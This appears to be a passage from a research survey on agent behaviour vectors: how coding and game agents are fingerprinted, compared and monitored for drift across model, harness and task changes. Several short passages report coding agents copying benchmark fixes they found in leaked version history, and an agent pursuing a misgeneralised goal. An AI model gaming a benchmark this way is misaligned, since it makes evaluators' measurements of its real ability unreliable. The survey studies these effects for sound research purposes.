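A more practical test is to use the descriptions and see whether results improve. Yan and colleagues added ten of the behaviours, with three examples of each, to the instructions of the original, untrained model. Its average score in Diplomacy rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65.

The paper reports ten games with the extra instructions and ten without, and a p-value of 0.006. But that p-value is consistent with 20 games in each condition. With ten, the same averages and spreads give a p-value between 0.05 and 0.07, so the improvement could be chance. The control games had no extra advice of any kind, so it isn't clear that these particular behaviours were responsible. Even a real improvement would not prove the descriptions true, because good advice can help a player whether or not training had taught the agent to follow it.

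*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) compared expert ratings with practical results. Its system uses language-model agents, rather than learned vectors, to find patterns. Some agents propose patterns from a sample of logs, and others check each pattern against all the logs. The resulting descriptions include counts that a reader can verify. For example, the system found that in 94 of 112 wrong runs that used Python, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematics.

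They used this system and a simpler one to write two reports on an agent that edits spreadsheets. Twelve experts rated the findings in the two reports almost equally, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, though they agreed very little about individual findings. Then 12 software engineers each had 90 minutes to improve the agent with the help of one report. The agent originally solved 27.0% of the test tasks. It solved 57.4% after changes by engineers who had this system's report, and 43.2% after changes by those who had the simpler system's report.

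The ratings had not reflected a difference that mattered in practice. However, every engineer in a group had the same report, so the experiment is more a comparison of two reports than of two systems. On a harder benchmark, the difference was only about two percentage points and not quite significant (p = 0.053).

None of the engineers worked without a report, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to the descriptions. An automated version of the spreadsheet test suggests their contribution could be small. A coding agent with neither logs nor a report raised the success rate from just over 40% to 78%. It reached 84% with the main system's reports and 79% with the simpler system's.

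## Vectors that describe a whole agent

A trajectory embedding describes a single run, which depends on the task and on chance as well as on the agent. An *agent vector* represents the agent itself. Researchers compute it from many of the agent's trajectories, usually by averaging, or from the probabilities the agent assigns to possible actions.

An agent vector can contain information about which agent it is (identity), how it tends to work when several ways are open to it (style), and how often it succeeds (competence). Two coding agents that each solve 60% of their tasks are equally competent, but their styles differ if one reads ten files before its first edit and the other edits at once and relies on tests. If one of them also gives every temporary file the same odd name, that name is enough to identify it but gives almost no information about how it works.

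### Two early agent vectors

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built an observer model called ToMnet. It watches an agent during a few past episodes and predicts what the agent will do in a new one. A network f turns each past episode τⱼ into a vector, and the sum of these vectors is the agent's "character" embedding:

e = Σⱼ f(τⱼ)

Another network summarises the current episode so far, and a third makes predictions from both summaries.

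In one experiment, agents moved through a grid with four objects, and each agent had a favourite. Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the character embedding to two numbers so that they could plot it. Agents with the same favourite object appeared close together in the plot, even when ToMnet had learned only to predict the next move.

They then tried a more varied population of trained neural networks. Some agents were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. An embedding of two numbers was now too small for good predictions, and the researchers could hardly make out any structure in one of eight. They therefore added a penalty on the amount of information in the embedding, and four of the eight numbers stopped carrying any. Two of the others showed the agent's type, and the remaining two showed its favourite object.

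The embeddings also split the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about. The researchers could describe the difference only after comparing the moves ToMnet predicted for the centres of the two groups. One group explored by following the wall on its left, and the other by following the wall on its right.

*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes similar vectors for human chess players. Its encoder turns each game into a vector of 512 numbers, and the average over a player's games is the player's vector. Training moves each game's vector closer to the average of the same player's other games and further from the averages of other players. Given 100 anonymous games by one player and 100 known games by each of 2,844 candidates, the encoder picked the right player 98% of the time. It did almost as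 well on players who were not in its training data.

But chess players memorise openings and repeat them, so a simple baseline that used only five opening moves from each game reached 93% accuracy. When the researchers kept only the moves from the fifteenth onwards, the baseline fell to about 25% and the encoder to 86%. This suggests the encoder recognises more than memorised openings. It also recognises more than playing strength, because its accuracy was 92.6% among players rated close to 1,900, although that test had fewer candidates to choose from.

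McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that openings still affected the vectors. In a t-SNE plot of strong players' vectors, computed without the opening moves, players who preferred the same first move lay near each other. The opening affects which positions arise later, so the vector partly reflects the situations a player gets into. The researchers also split individual players' games as White into those that began with the king's pawn and those that began with the queen's pawn. On average, the vectors for one player's two groups of games were as far apart as the vectors of different players. The vector therefore identifies a player well as long as the mix of openings stays the same, but it falls well short of capturing a fixed style that shows in every game.

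### Scoring the same runs with every agent

Agents have a similar problem. A coding agent that makes a bad edit early on spends the rest of the run dealing with errors that other agents never see. If we average over each agent's own runs, we compare agents in different situations.

Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, avoid this by asking every agent about the same recorded steps:

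1. Collect a fixed set of *reference trajectories*. They can come from any agents.
2. At each step, let the agent's harness build its usual input from the task and the recorded actions and observations up to that point.
3. Calculate the log-probability ℓ that the agent gives to the action in the log. The agent doesn't act, so there is no need to run the environment.
4. Subtract the agent's average log-probability ℓ̄ over all M steps.

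The result is a vector with one coordinate for each recorded step s:

zₛ = (ℓₛ − ℓ̄) / √M

The distance D between two agents is the ordinary straight-line distance between their vectors.

Suppose there is one reference trajectory with three actions, and agents A and B give them these probabilities:

| Recorded action | Probability from A | Probability from B | A, log minus average | B, log minus average |
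|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Edit the file | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the tests | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

The probabilities in each column don't have to add up to 1, because each row is a separate decision. The agents differ by 1.39 on reading, by 0 on editing and by 1.39 on testing, so D = √((1.39² + 0² + 1.39²)/3), or 1.13.

If B gave half as much probability to every recorded action (0.1, 0.2 and 0.4), each logarithm and their average would fall by 0.69, so B's vector wouldn't change. Subtracting the average removes the overall level of probability an agent gives the recorded actions and keeps how probable each one is relative to the others.

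These coordinates have a clear meaning, unlike those of most learned vectors, because each corresponds to a known action in a known situation. To see why two agents are far apart, a researcher can read the steps that contribute most to D². In the example, reading and testing each contribute half.

### Why the distance should reflect behaviour

The reference trajectories may be unlike anything the two agents would do themselves, so it isn't obvious that D reveals how they behave when they run. The quantity that Fujikawa and colleagues wanted to estimate is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agents' own trajectories. An agent's probability of producing a given trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the task, the observations and the actions. The task and the environment are the same for both agents, so they cancel when we divide one agent's probability by the other's,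 which leaves only the actions:

K = E_A [ Σₜ log ( π_A(aₜ | hₜ) / π_B(aₜ | hₜ) ) ]

Here π_A and π_B are the agents' action probabilities, hₜ is the history before step t, and E_A is the average over A's own runs. K is zero if the agents behave identically. Measuring K directly requires running every agent and scoring each agent's runs with every other agent.

To see how K relates to D, let Y be the logarithm in this formula for a single step. The average of e^(−Y) over A's choices is exactly 1, because it adds up B's probabilities. If Y is small, e^(−Y) is close to 1 − Y + Y²/2, so the average of Y must be close to half the average of Y². K adds up the average of Y over the steps of a run, and D² is an average of squared differences in log-probability. This gives

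K ≈ (T/2) D²

where T is the average length of a reference trajectory.

The approximation is accurate only for nearly identical agents. Suppose A chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. If B's probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the true divergence is 0.00503 and the approximation gives 0.00505. If B's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the true divergence is 1.61 and the approximation gives 3.94.

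Fujikawa and colleagues proved a limit on the error under two assumptions. The first is that the two agents' log-probabilities for any possible action never differ by more than ε. The second is that the probability of any event differs by at most λ between the reference trajectories and the agents' own runs. Then

| K − (T/2) D² | ≤ ε³T_A/6 + λT_max ε²/2 + μ²/(2T)

where T_A is the average length of A's runs, T_max is the longest run allowed, and μ is the average difference between the agents' total log-probabilities for a reference trajectory. The ε³ term comes from replacing Y with Y²/2. The λ term is the cost of using histories that the agents wouldn't have reached themselves, and it grows with the length of the runs. The μ² term comes from subtracting the averages. A finite number of reference trajectories adds a sampling error, which shrinks as the number grows.

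Two language models can easily violate the first assumption, since one may give almost no probability to an action the other often takes. Fujikawa and colleagues therefore also measured K directly for eight models on 988 tasks from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Each model played every task and scored all 7,904 runs, which gave 28 pairs of models.

Across the pairs, estimated and measured divergence had a rank correlation of 0.95. Another version of the method, which adds up the log-probabilities within each trajectory before subtracting the average, had a rank correlation of 0.94. But both versions overestimated the size of the divergence. For the median pair, the estimate was 7.5 times the measured value with the first version and 74 times with the second. Using 3,200 reference trajectories instead of 100 left these factors almost unchanged, so sampling error can't be the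 cause.

The distances therefore show which agents are more alike, but not how different they are. The test was also fairly easy, because the reference trajectories came from the same eight models. With reference trajectories from only two of them, and slightly different scoring, the rank correlation was 0.88.

### Predicting success without running the agent

Fujikawa and colleagues next made vectors for 100 open-weight language models, all in the same harness. Two of the models produced the 500 reference trajectories in ALFWorld (10,388 steps in total), and the others only scored them. The team also ran every model on 50 tasks from each of four benchmarks to measure its success rate. They then predicted each model's success rate from its own vector and the other 99 models' vectors and success rates.

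The table shows the correlation between predicted and true success rates. The predictions in the first column of results use only the number of parameters. "Nearest models" averages the success rates of the closest models, and "linear" fits a regularised linear regression to the coordinates.

| Benchmark | Size only | Nearest models | Linear | Linear plus size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household text game) | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
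| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| MiniWoB++ (small web tasks) | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

On ALFWorld, the prediction from the nearest models had a typical error of nine percentage points. The agent's average log-probability, which the method subtracts, correlated only weakly with success (0.20). The useful information is therefore in how a model's probabilities for specific actions vary with the situation, rather than in how probable it rates the recorded actions overall.

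The vectors clearly contain information about competence, especially in the environment that supplied the reference trajectories. On the web tasks, they added no information beyond size. But averaged over the three other benchmarks, size and vector together reached 0.81, versus 0.72 for size alone, so some of the information transfers to other environments.

### Whether neighbours act alike

Vectors could predict success well without capturing style. To test for this, Fujikawa and colleagues took each model's five nearest neighbours on the map and compared how all the models had acted on the same tasks. One of their measures was *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of actions into another, divided by the length of the longer sequence.

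The table shows how much closer, in standard deviations, the neighbours' action sequences were than those of the remaining models. Higher numbers mean more similar behaviour. For other columns, the researchers chose the five neighbours by size, model family or measured success rate. For the last column, they chose neighbours by vector again, after using regression to remove the similarity that success rates and size could explain.

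| Benchmark | Vector | Size | Family | Success rate | Vector, after removing success and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| TextWorld | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| BFCL | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| MiniWoB++ | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

In ALFWorld, this is good evidence that the vectors contain information about style. Models that are close on the map act more alike than models that succeed equally often. The effect doesn't depend on resemblance within model families. It was still 0.60 when all neighbours had to come from other families, and 0.31 after also removing the effects of success and size.

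In the other environments, neighbours also act alike, but mostly no more than expected from their success rates and sizes. The similarity beyond that is somewhat greater for short-range habits, such as which action tends to follow which. This is plausible because the vectors consist of probabilities for single actions.

The similarity also faded with distance, and by about the thirtieth neighbour, models were no more alike than average. Each model attempted each task only once, so it is unclear how the differences between models compare with those between repeated runs of the same model.

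The method also needs the log-probability of an action that someone else chose, which many commercial services don't provide. For models on those services, researchers have to work from the logs.

### Fingerprints from the logs alone

Recognising an agent from its logs doesn't require a neural network. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared ten coding agents by which actions they took and in what order. A classifier assigned unseen trajectories to the right agent with 85.7% accuracy, whereas guessing among nine agents would give 11.1%. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point when Oderinwale kept all runs of each task together in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier wasn't relying on memorised tasks.

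The features are easy to read. For each agent, Oderinwale found the pair of consecutive actions that distinguished it most from the others:

| Agent | Most distinctive pair | Times as common as the baseline | Share of the agent's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 in DARS | Search, then create a file | 31.6 | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 in Moatless | Edit, then submit | 15.7 | 6.4% |
| Claude 3.5 in Agentless | Test, then test again | 12.5 | 11.1% |
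| Claude 4 in SWE-agent | Read a file, then read another | 5.0 | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o in SWE-agent | Test, then edit | 3.3 | 14.1% |

An agent's most distinctive habit can be rare. Searching and then creating a file is the best sign of DeepSeek-R1 in DARS, but it makes up only about one in 45 of its action pairs. Claude 4's habit of reading file after file is less distinctive but accounts for most of what it does.

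Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, did something similar on a much larger scale, with 143,209 trajectories from 125 configurations, each a language model with a particular harness and settings. A program with fixed rules sorted every tool call into categories such as searching, reading, editing and testing. For the main test, they described each configuration with eight numbers. Four measure how much it explores, reads files, edits code and runs tests. The other four measure how varied its actions are, how often it switches between kinds of action, whether it reviews its changes after the last edit, and whether it stops without a passing test. They left out success, the number of actions and the names of tools.

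One study divided 413 code repositories into two halves, computed a profile for each of 111 configurations on each half, and matched the profiles across the halves by cosine similarity. The nearest profile belonged to the same configuration 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing. Profiles built from only the four action measures matched correctly 62.6% of the time, and those built from only the other four measures did so 56.8% of the time.

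They also tested directly whether equally competent agents can differ in style. They found 60 pairs of configurations with the same harness, different models and success rates within one percentage point of each other. Of these pairs, 96.7% differed reliably on at least three of six measures of how the agents worked. To find out how often this would happen by chance, they split the runs of single configurations into random halves and compared the halves. The halves differed on three or more measures in only 0.78% of comparisons.

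The control makes this strong evidence that equally competent agents can differ in style. But Badertdinov and Golubev point out that two agents with the same success rate may have solved different tasks, which could explain some of the difference in how they worked. In some of the pairs, however, large differences remained on tasks that both agents solved in all five attempts.

### Model, harness or task?

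An agent vector may describe the language model, the harness or the tasks that the agent happened to get. If every model in a collection runs in its own harness on its own tasks, no analysis of the vectors can separate the three.

Tasks are the easiest to control because researchers can give every agent the same ones. In the test with 413 repositories, the configurations did not all face the same mix of tasks. A configuration that got unusually hard tasks in both halves could have two similar profiles for that reason alone. Badertdinov and Golubev therefore don't treat the 85.1% as proof of a style independent of the task.

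Another of their tests is more convincing on this point. They ran 16 configurations on the same 111 tasks in five programming languages and subtracted each task's average from the features. Profiles from three languages matched the right configuration in the other two 90.3% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

The harness is harder to separate from the model, and sometimes it determines nearly everything the agent does. Agentless, one of the harnesses in Oderinwale's comparison, takes the model through a fixed procedure, and its successful and failed runs both averaged 13 steps. Recognising such an agent means recognising its procedure, whichever model it uses.

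Oderinwale also measured how far apart agents' action distributions were, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The same model in two harnesses scored 0.533, about the same as models of different generations from the same family (0.518). A model trained on another model's trajectories was much closer to its teacher, at 0.250. The harness comparison includes very few cases, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

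When Badertdinov and Golubev kept only the 107 configurations that used the same general-purpose harness, matching was as accurate as before, at 85.5%. The profiles must therefore also reflect the models or their settings.

The same model can have quite different vectors under different settings. With Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, the agent reviewed its changes after the last edit in 12.7% of runs at the lowest reasoning effort tested and 66.8% at the highest. The share of runs with such a review is one of the eight features in the profile.

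Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, describe a log as a "joint product of the model and its execution environment", but they tried to identify only the model. They gave 24 models the same small coding tasks, designed to bring out particular decisions. In one task, the first test run fails with a temporary error, and the agent can either retry or investigate. Accuracy was between 91% and 99%, depending on the harness. But they collected separate reference runs for each of the three harnesses, so the result doesn't show that a model can be recognised in a harness for which it has no reference runs.

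The best way to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness is to vary one while keeping the other fixed. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* does this with 64,380 runs on a benchmark of real programming tasks. It covers three language models that each ran in six to eight harnesses, and 33 models that ran in the same harness. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the model, the choice of harness explained a median of 78% of the variation in how the agents divided their time between actions. The figure was 56% for GPT-4o and 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among runs of a similar type, the harness explained more of the variation than the model did in 44 of 63 comparisons, but for long, exploratory runs the model explained more in 12 of 18.

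By contrast, when Fujikawa and colleagues projected their map of 12 language models in 12 harnesses onto two dimensions, the main axis separated the language models, and the harnesses caused smaller shifts around each one. The two results are compatible because the 12 harnesses were variations on one design, with the same instructions and tools. They differed only in how much history the model saw, whether it rewrote a plan at each step and whether it reasoned before acting. The frameworks in *Same Signal, Different Semantics* differ in their tools, prompts and workflows. How much the harness contributes to an agent vector therefore depends on how varied the harnesses in the collection are.

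If the effects of harness components simply added up, researchers could measure each one separately. Fujikawa and colleagues tested this by measuring how much each component shifted a model's vector and adding the shifts for two components:

z(both) ≈ z(basic) + Δ₁ + Δ₂

On customer-service tasks, the predicted and measured shifts pointed in nearly the same direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.90. On ALFWorld the median was only 0.63, and the typical error was about as large as the shift itself. The effects of some components also overlap. Planning and reasoning together shifted the vectors only about three quarters as far as the sum of their separate shifts. So a harness component doesn't have a fixed effect that can be subtracted from every agent's vector.

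The harness can even change whether a habit goes with success or failure. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, 47 configurations solved more tasks in runs with fewer errors, while 48 solved more in runs with more errors. A long series of actions after an error may mean that one agent is stuck and that another is fixing the problem. A coordinate of an agent vector that measures the error rate therefore doesn't show by itself whether the agent is doing well.

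In most configurations, shorter runs succeed more often, but the strength of this relationship varies. The framework explained 64% of that variation and the model family only 10%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the analysis had 43 frameworks and only six model families, and more categories can fit more noise. Randomly shuffled framework labels explained 33% on average. Still, fewer than 5% of the shuffles explained more than about 45%, so the framework does affect how strongly run length is related to success.

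### What identification leaves open

A classifier can recognise an agent from a single consistent difference, even a trivial one. In the general-purpose harness, Claude Opus 5 used the option for short output in 99.8% of its test runs, compared with 22.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Checking for that option would separate the two models quite well, but wouldn't reveal when they test, what they test or how they respond to failures.

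Very different sets of features can also identify the same agents. In chess, five opening moves did nearly as well as the full encoder. In the coding profiles, either half of the eight features was enough to identify the right configuration among 111 more than half the time. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that any particular set of features is the agent's style. Badertdinov and Golubev call their profiles "low-level operational signatures" and don't interpret them as evidence of problem-solving strategies or reasoning.

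Removing features and measuring the loss of accuracy shows which ones the classifier needs, but it can miss habits that are important to how the agent works. If two habits always occur together, removing either one alone doesn't lower accuracy. A habit that all agents share doesn't help identify them, even if it takes up most of every run.

To describe a style, researchers have to look at behaviour again, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did when they compared predicted moves and found the two ways of following walls. With Agent Behavior Maps, researchers could read the recorded steps on which two agents disagree most, then put both in new situations of the same kind and check whether the agents act differently there.

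Researchers could also change a suspected habit, for instance by telling an agent to run the tests after every edit. If the classifier still identifies the agent, it must rely at least partly on something else. If the classifier no longer does, the habit probably helped identify the agent, though the instruction may have changed other behaviour too. Broader descriptions, such as the planful and deliberate factors that Zhao and colleagues derived from labelled steps, need the same kind of check before anyone treats them as the meaning of an agent vector.

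## How a change in the agent changes what its vector means

An agent vector computed from March's logs will rarely match one computed from June's. The difference may come from a change in the agent, its tasks, its environment, or the observer model that turns its logs into vectors. Researchers need to know which of these changed before they can apply an interpretation of the March vector to the June one.

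### Four reasons for a vector to move

The probability of a trajectory τ is a product of three parts. In a slightly shortened version of the notation that Fujikawa and colleagues use for their maps of agents,

P(τ) = w(x) · Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · Πₜ E(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here w(x) is how often task x comes up, π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the agent takes action aₜ after the history hₜ, and E(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the environment responds with the observation oₜ₊₁. The observer model f then turns each trajectory into a vector, and the agent vector is the average:

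v = Σ_τ P(τ) f(τ)

A change in any of the four ingredients can move v:

- A new *policy* changes π, the agent's rule for choosing actions.
- New tasks change w.
- A new environment changes E.
- A retrained observer model changes f, which can move even the vectors of old logs.

An agent's policy depends on both the language model and its harness, so it can change while the model's weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from 2026. The company had changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug made the harness delete it at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices, although the model was the same.

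A new environment can change an agent's actions without changing its policy, because the agent then has different histories. As in Commit0, part of the version history in another programming benchmark revealed the official fixes. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared eight models in the same harness before and after removing this part of the history. The success rate fell by 8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 5 for Kimi 2.6 and 2 for Qwen 3.6-flash, and rose for none of the eight. Agents that had copied a fix now had to find the bug, so their vectors would probably have moved too.

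### One movement, several explanations

Suppose a run of a coding agent gets the vector (1, 0) if the agent reads the code before its first edit, and (0, 1) if it edits first. The average over all runs was (0.8, 0.2) in March and (0.4, 0.6) in June.

One possible explanation is that the agent has always read first on bug reports and edited first on feature requests. Its policy would then be unchanged, but bug reports fell from 80% of its tasks in March to 40% in June.

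Another possibility is that bug reports still make up 80% of the tasks, but an update has made the agent read first on only half of those reports. Since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the agent vector again moves to (0.4, 0.6).

The two agent vectors are the same in both scenarios, so no analysis of them can determine which scenario happened. Statisticians call such a cause *non-identifiable*. Retraining the observer so that it no longer counts listing a directory as reading could also produce the same movement.

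The full logs contain more information than the vectors. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, use the fact that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an old and a new distribution splits into one term for each part of the process. For trajectories, this gives

KL(new ‖ old) = task term + policy term + environment term

where the policy and environment terms add up the differences at each step, averaged over the new runs. Only the task term is above zero in the first scenario, and only the policy term in the second. But calculating these terms requires knowing the task of each run and estimating the probabilities of actions and responses, which is hard when both are long texts.

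The split is less clear for a summary such as the average vector. Suppose an agent used to open 2 files on small tasks and 10 on large ones, and now opens 2 and 20. Meanwhile, the share of large tasks has risen from 20% to 50%. The table shows the average number of files opened:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% large tasks | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 50% large tasks | 6.0 | 11.0 |

The average rose by 7.4. If we change the tasks first and then the policy, the tasks account for 2.4 and the policy for 5.0. In the opposite order, the policy accounts for 2.0 and the tasks for 5.4. Budhathoki and colleagues average each change's contribution over all possible orders. This average, called the *Shapley value*, is 3.9 for the tasks and 3.5 for the policy. The convention is sensible, but it doesn't show that each change made the other's effect larger.

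Some changes don't appear in the logs. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes runs of Claude Code that took far longer than their commands should have. The harness was sending each shell command to a second model for a safety check. The researchers' system couldn't deliver these requests, so every command waited about two minutes. The agent's transcript showed none of this, and the researchers found the cause only by inspecting the traffic to the models.

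### When the label stops fitting

A vector's label can also become wrong while the vector stays the same. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. "Goes for the coin" would have been a reasonable label for these logs, but when the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

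An observer that reads only the moves could give the runs nearly the same vectors in both cases. The label was arguably wrong from the start, because moving right and going for the coin required the same moves in every training level. A label that describes a purpose therefore needs a test where different purposes lead to different actions. In another of their experiments, an agent had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so "looks for something yellow" describes it better than "looks for the line".

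The same command can come to serve a different function for a coding agent. Searching a project's version history is a normal way to investigate a bug. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* describes a test in which the full history was left in place and the bug description mentioned an earlier, related issue. Claude Code searched the history for that issue, found a commit containing the change it needed, and followed it almost line for line. The researchers consider the search reasonable, because a human developer would have done the same. But the label "investigates the bug" no longer fits, because the search supplied the fix. If the observer records only command names, this step has the same vector as an ordinary search.

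Alarms triggered by movement can't detect this problem, so someone has to reread a sample of logs from time to time and check whether the labels still fit.

### How quickly agents change

An agent can change its behaviour within a run without changing its policy. The grid-world agents that Kobayashi and colleagues studied switched subgoals several times per task but followed the same policy throughout. The most probable action changed because the history hₜ had changed. Vectors for single steps can show such a switch, while a trajectory embedding blends the subgoals into one vector.

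During training, π changes, usually gradually over many runs. Some agents also learn after training, for instance by keeping notes between runs. When Rabinowitz and colleagues added up past episodes to describe an agent's character, they assumed that the agent did not change between episodes.

A new model, a different memory system or new instructions can change the policy overnight. Such changes can also overlap, as they did in Claude Code in the spring of 2026:

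| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 |

Anthropic says each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". At first the company found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. InfoQ (2026) reports that an outside audit of 6,852 session logs found a shift from researching first to editing first, much like the shift in the two scenarios above.

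### What averages hide

Each run of an agent can be represented by a vector with two coordinates, the shares of steps spent reading and editing. If an agent only reads in half its runs (1, 0) and only edits in the rest (0, 1), its average vector is (0.5, 0.5), which matches none of its runs. Another agent that divides every run equally between reading and editing has the same average, although the two never behave alike.

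Reporting the spread as well as the average distinguishes these agents. The average squared distance from the mean is 0.5 for the agent that switches and 0 for the other. But the spread doesn't show whether the agent switched once, perhaps after an update, or goes back and forth from run to run. Researchers have to look at the vectors in chronological order to find that out.

Averages over time can mislead too. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) tracked how much of a known correct fix was still missing from a coding agent's work at each point in a run. They note that the average over many runs can fall gradually even if each run makes a single sharp drop. For example, if four runs drop from 1 to 0 at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length, the average falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.

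They therefore also record when each run first reaches a given level. The same idea works for software updates. If users receive an update on different days, the average over all users changes gradually, even though each agent changed abruptly. Counting days from each user's update makes the jump visible.

### Keeping some parts fixed

The simplest way to rule out f as the cause of any movement in the vector is to use a *frozen observer*, whose weights never change. But a frozen observer becomes outdated as the agent changes. If it counts only reads, edits and tests, and a new version of the agent delegates half its work to subagents, the vector has no coordinate for delegation. A learned observer will produce some vector for an unfamiliar action, but nobody has checked what that vector means.

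Giving the agent *fixed tasks* in an unchanged environment keeps w and E the same. This requires running every version of the agent on these tasks, and the results may not apply to the agent's real work. Anthropic's internal tests did not at first reproduce any of the three problems with Claude Code. The bug that deleted reasoning began only after a session had been idle for an hour, so tasks without such breaks would never trigger it. A broader set of tests later showed that the instruction to write less had lowered one score by 3%.

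*Shared reference trajectories*, which Fujikawa and colleagues use for their maps, isolate the policy most directly because every agent scores the same recorded steps. But researchers can't measure with them how agents differ in situations the recorded runs never reach, and a new agent may soon leave the recorded path.

In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how soon this happens. She interrupted runs of a coding agent, rebuilt the environment as it was at that point, and let the same model or a different one continue. She counted how many of the remaining recorded steps came before the first action that differed from the recording. The table shows the averages for runs interrupted 30% of the way through.

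| Model in the recorded run | Same model continues | Other model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74% | 8% |

After a change of model, a fixed log therefore soon consists almost entirely of situations that the new agent would not have reached in that run. The probabilities it assigns in those situations do measure its policy, but they may reveal little about what it does when left to run. The middle column shows that the smaller model usually departed from its own recording, even though both models ran at a setting meant to make their output repeatable. Any comparison of an old agent with a new one should therefore also compare the old agent with itself. The experiment covered only two small models, which solved at most 3% of the tasks, so the exact percentages may not apply to stronger agents.

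Researchers compute *time-windowed vectors* separately for each day, week or other period instead of averaging over the agent's whole history. Short windows are noisy. If an agent reads first in 80% of its runs, the share in a window of 25 runs will typically be off by about 8 percentage points (√(0.8 × 0.2/25) = 0.08). With 400 runs the error falls to 2 points, but at 20 runs a day, such a window lasts 20 days. Two of the three problems with Claude Code didn't last that long. A window covering only April would mix at least four versions of the agent: one with both of the earlier problems, one with only the bug, one with neither, and one with the new instruction. Starting a new window at each known update helps, but not with unrecorded changes.

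### Rotating a retrained observer's vectors

Researchers sometimes have to retrain the observer, for instance when agents get new tools. The new vectors may contain the same information as the old ones but be rotated, so comparing the two sets directly is meaningless.

Linguists had this problem with historical texts. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, trained separate word vectors for each decade to follow changes in meaning, such as that of "broadcast" from scattering seeds to transmitting signals. Each decade's vectors came out in an arbitrary orientation. To align them, they used *orthogonal Procrustes*, which finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings the vectors of known *anchor points* as close together as possible:

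minimise Σᵢ ‖Qxᵢ − yᵢ‖², where QᵀQ = I

For an observer model, xᵢ is the new vector of anchor i and yᵢ is its old vector. The condition QᵀQ = I allows only rotations and reflections, so the distances between the new vectors stay the same. There is an exact solution in three steps:

1. Compute the matrix M = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ.
2. Use singular value decomposition to write M as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ only stretches or shrinks along the axes.
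3. Leave out the stretching, which gives Q = UVᵀ.

Suppose one anchor has moved from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and another from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). Everything has turned by 90 degrees. The calculation gives a Q that reverses this turn by sending each point (p, q) to (q, −p).

Before the observer was retrained, agents A and B both had the vector (0.8, 0.2). After retraining, A's vector is (−0.2, 0.8) and B's is (−0.6, 0.4). The alignment Q moves A's vector back to (0.8, 0.2), but it moves B's to (0.4, 0.6), which still differs from B's original vector.

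#### Choosing anchors

The alignment depends on the anchors themselves not having changed. Suppose the observer's vector space hasn't rotated, but one of two anchors has really moved by 40 degrees. The best fit turns every vector back by 20 degrees, so both anchors seem to have moved by 20 degrees, including the one that stayed still.

This is hard to avoid with words. *An Improved Historical Embedding without Alignment* (2019) notes that the method assumes most words keep their meaning or change little. *Fake it Till You Make it* (2021) warns that using all shared words as anchors can make a word look similar in two periods even when its meaning has changed. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026) instead aligns historical Sinhala texts using 210 anchor words, and reports the size of the rotation and the remaining error.

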